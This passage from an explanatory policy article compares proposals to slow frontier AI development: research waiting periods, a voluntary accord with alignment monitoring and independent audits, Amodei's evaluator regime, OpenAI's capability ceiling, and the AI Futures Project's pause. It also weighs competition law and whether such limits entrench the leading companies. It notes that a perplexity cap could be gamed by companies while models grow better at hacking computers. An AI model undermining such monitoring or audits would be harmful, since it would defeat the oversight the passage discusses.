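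|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period slows progress most when new models are very good at research. Suppose a new model would make research 20 percent faster. A company that keeps using its old model during a 14-day wait falls about two days behind where it would have been. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company falls a week behind. These delays add up with every new model.

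The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic's own rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so it might cause less delay than the table's estimates. A rival that didn't wait would also gain on Anthropic during each wait, which may be why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and proposed 60 to 90 for everyone.

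### An accord without a speed limit

The companies had an opportunity to agree on something in September. On the 29th, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Gan describes four layers of protection that each company promised to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned;
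- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the results.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It mentions that governments might later turn these steps into law, but it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. This is not surprising, because Trump had said only days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported.

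Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. The audits could make AI safer at any given speed, but companies might give up some of that safety to go faster. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, companies speed up, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk.

A voluntary promise to go slower would also fail in this model, because every company would do better by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about such promises, provided that the companies can check on one another and are frightened enough. The accord could help them check if the auditors reported to all the signatories, but it does not require companies to publish their audit results.

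### Three proposals for slowing everyone down

By early December there were three prominent proposals for limits that would apply to more than one company. They differ in what they would limit and how long they would hold AI back.

| | Amodei | OpenAI | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | A wait before new models can help with research, and a block on models whose safety lags behind their abilities | How far AI may exceed human ability | A pause in AI research as soon as possible, then a negotiated slowdown |
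| Who would set it | US law | Agreement between AI companies | International agreement, including China |
| Attitude to a full pause | Infeasible and undesirable | Wants to keep building smarter AI | Wants one now |

Amodei wants legislation that would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test the models, and every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, and could also stop a company from training a model or using it internally if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

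This plan would deal with several of the problems in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Evaluators could see whether a rival had really stopped, and because the law would apply to everyone, no company would have to slow down first. Its weakness is that officials would have to judge when a model was too dangerous, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that. Lifland supports the testing and the evaluators, and thinks the government should have the power to block models despite "many huge problems". But he would rather pace AI by capping the compute companies use for AI research. Officials can count chips more easily than they can judge a company's argument that its model is safe.

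In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would agree on a limit and need adequate safeguards before exceeding it. The limits would rise over time.

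The companies would need to measure capability to enforce a limit like this. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always assigns the correct next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10, and a better model has a lower score. Perplexity is precise, takes little compute to calculate, and works for models from any company.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. This can make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Kaplan still published Anthropic's figures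 and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, so the two companies may yet agree on a better measure.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing and also try to slow China down.

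The main disagreement with Amodei is over whether safety researchers need an extra year or two, or many years. The United States might gain part of a year or two without China's help, but its lead is far too short for a slowdown of many years. Someone who accepts Lifland's estimate that they need many years has to build the plan around an agreement with China, however difficult that looks.

Of the three plans, only the AI Futures Project's would begin with a complete stop, and it would require the most from governments that have so far agreed only to talk and to report accidents. Amodei's plan is much closer to something Congress could pass, but Lifland's estimates suggest that its waiting period would gain only months.

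### Is it legal to slow down together?

A company is free to slow down by itself, but agreeing with competitors to do so is legally riskier, because competition law is partly meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back better products. That is why Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination will need government support.

American law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan points to Justice Department guidance on joint research and on groups that set technical standards. Officials judge qualifying arrangements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of treating them as automatically illegal. An agreement on how to test models fits the guidance fairly well, but an agreement that nobody will train a stronger model before a certain date is much closer to what the law is meant to prevent.

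A law firm that Gan cites says even the White House accord may raise competition concerns, because the companies promised to meet regularly to set standards. Gan suggests keeping agreements about safety and the pace of research separate from any discussion of prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

A slowdown might not hurt customers in the short run. Companies that used less compute for research could use more of it to serve customers, who might get cheaper or faster access to existing models but would have to wait longer for better ones. A competition authority would have to weigh these effects against a reduced risk of catastrophe, a comparison far outside its usual work. Congress could settle the question with a law that limits every company directly, because the companies would then be obeying a rule rather than making a private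 agreement.

### Do joint limits protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want limits to protect their position. The AI Daily Brief lists this among the objections to the employees' July statement. Another objection was that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

In models of racing, a company can sincerely want everyone to stop and still have good reason not to stop alone. But companies in these models also do better financially when all of them slow down, so profit alone could explain why executives ask for joint limits. An executive's support for such limits is therefore weak evidence of concern for the public, though the limits could still be good for everyone else.

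It is more useful to ask which companies a particular limit would hold back:

- A waiting period for models that advance the frontier applies mainly to the leader. Companies behind it could keep using their own models for research and catch up.
- A ceiling on capability also stops the leader first. The others can keep improving until they reach the ceiling too.
- If every company had to cut its research by the same proportion, the order of the companies would probably stay the same, which suits whoever is ahead.
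- Compulsory tests and audits cost a small company a larger share of its income, so they favour big companies unless the law exempts small ones.

Amodei says Anthropic has tried to protect small companies. He cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which apply many of their requirements only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that these exemptions spare them the extra work, and their experience is better evidence than the wording of the laws.

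Parts of Amodei's proposal would also burden Anthropic. He opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause and, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, says a company should remain liable even if it has complied with every AI safety law. A company that wanted regulation only as protection would be more likely to ask for less liability.
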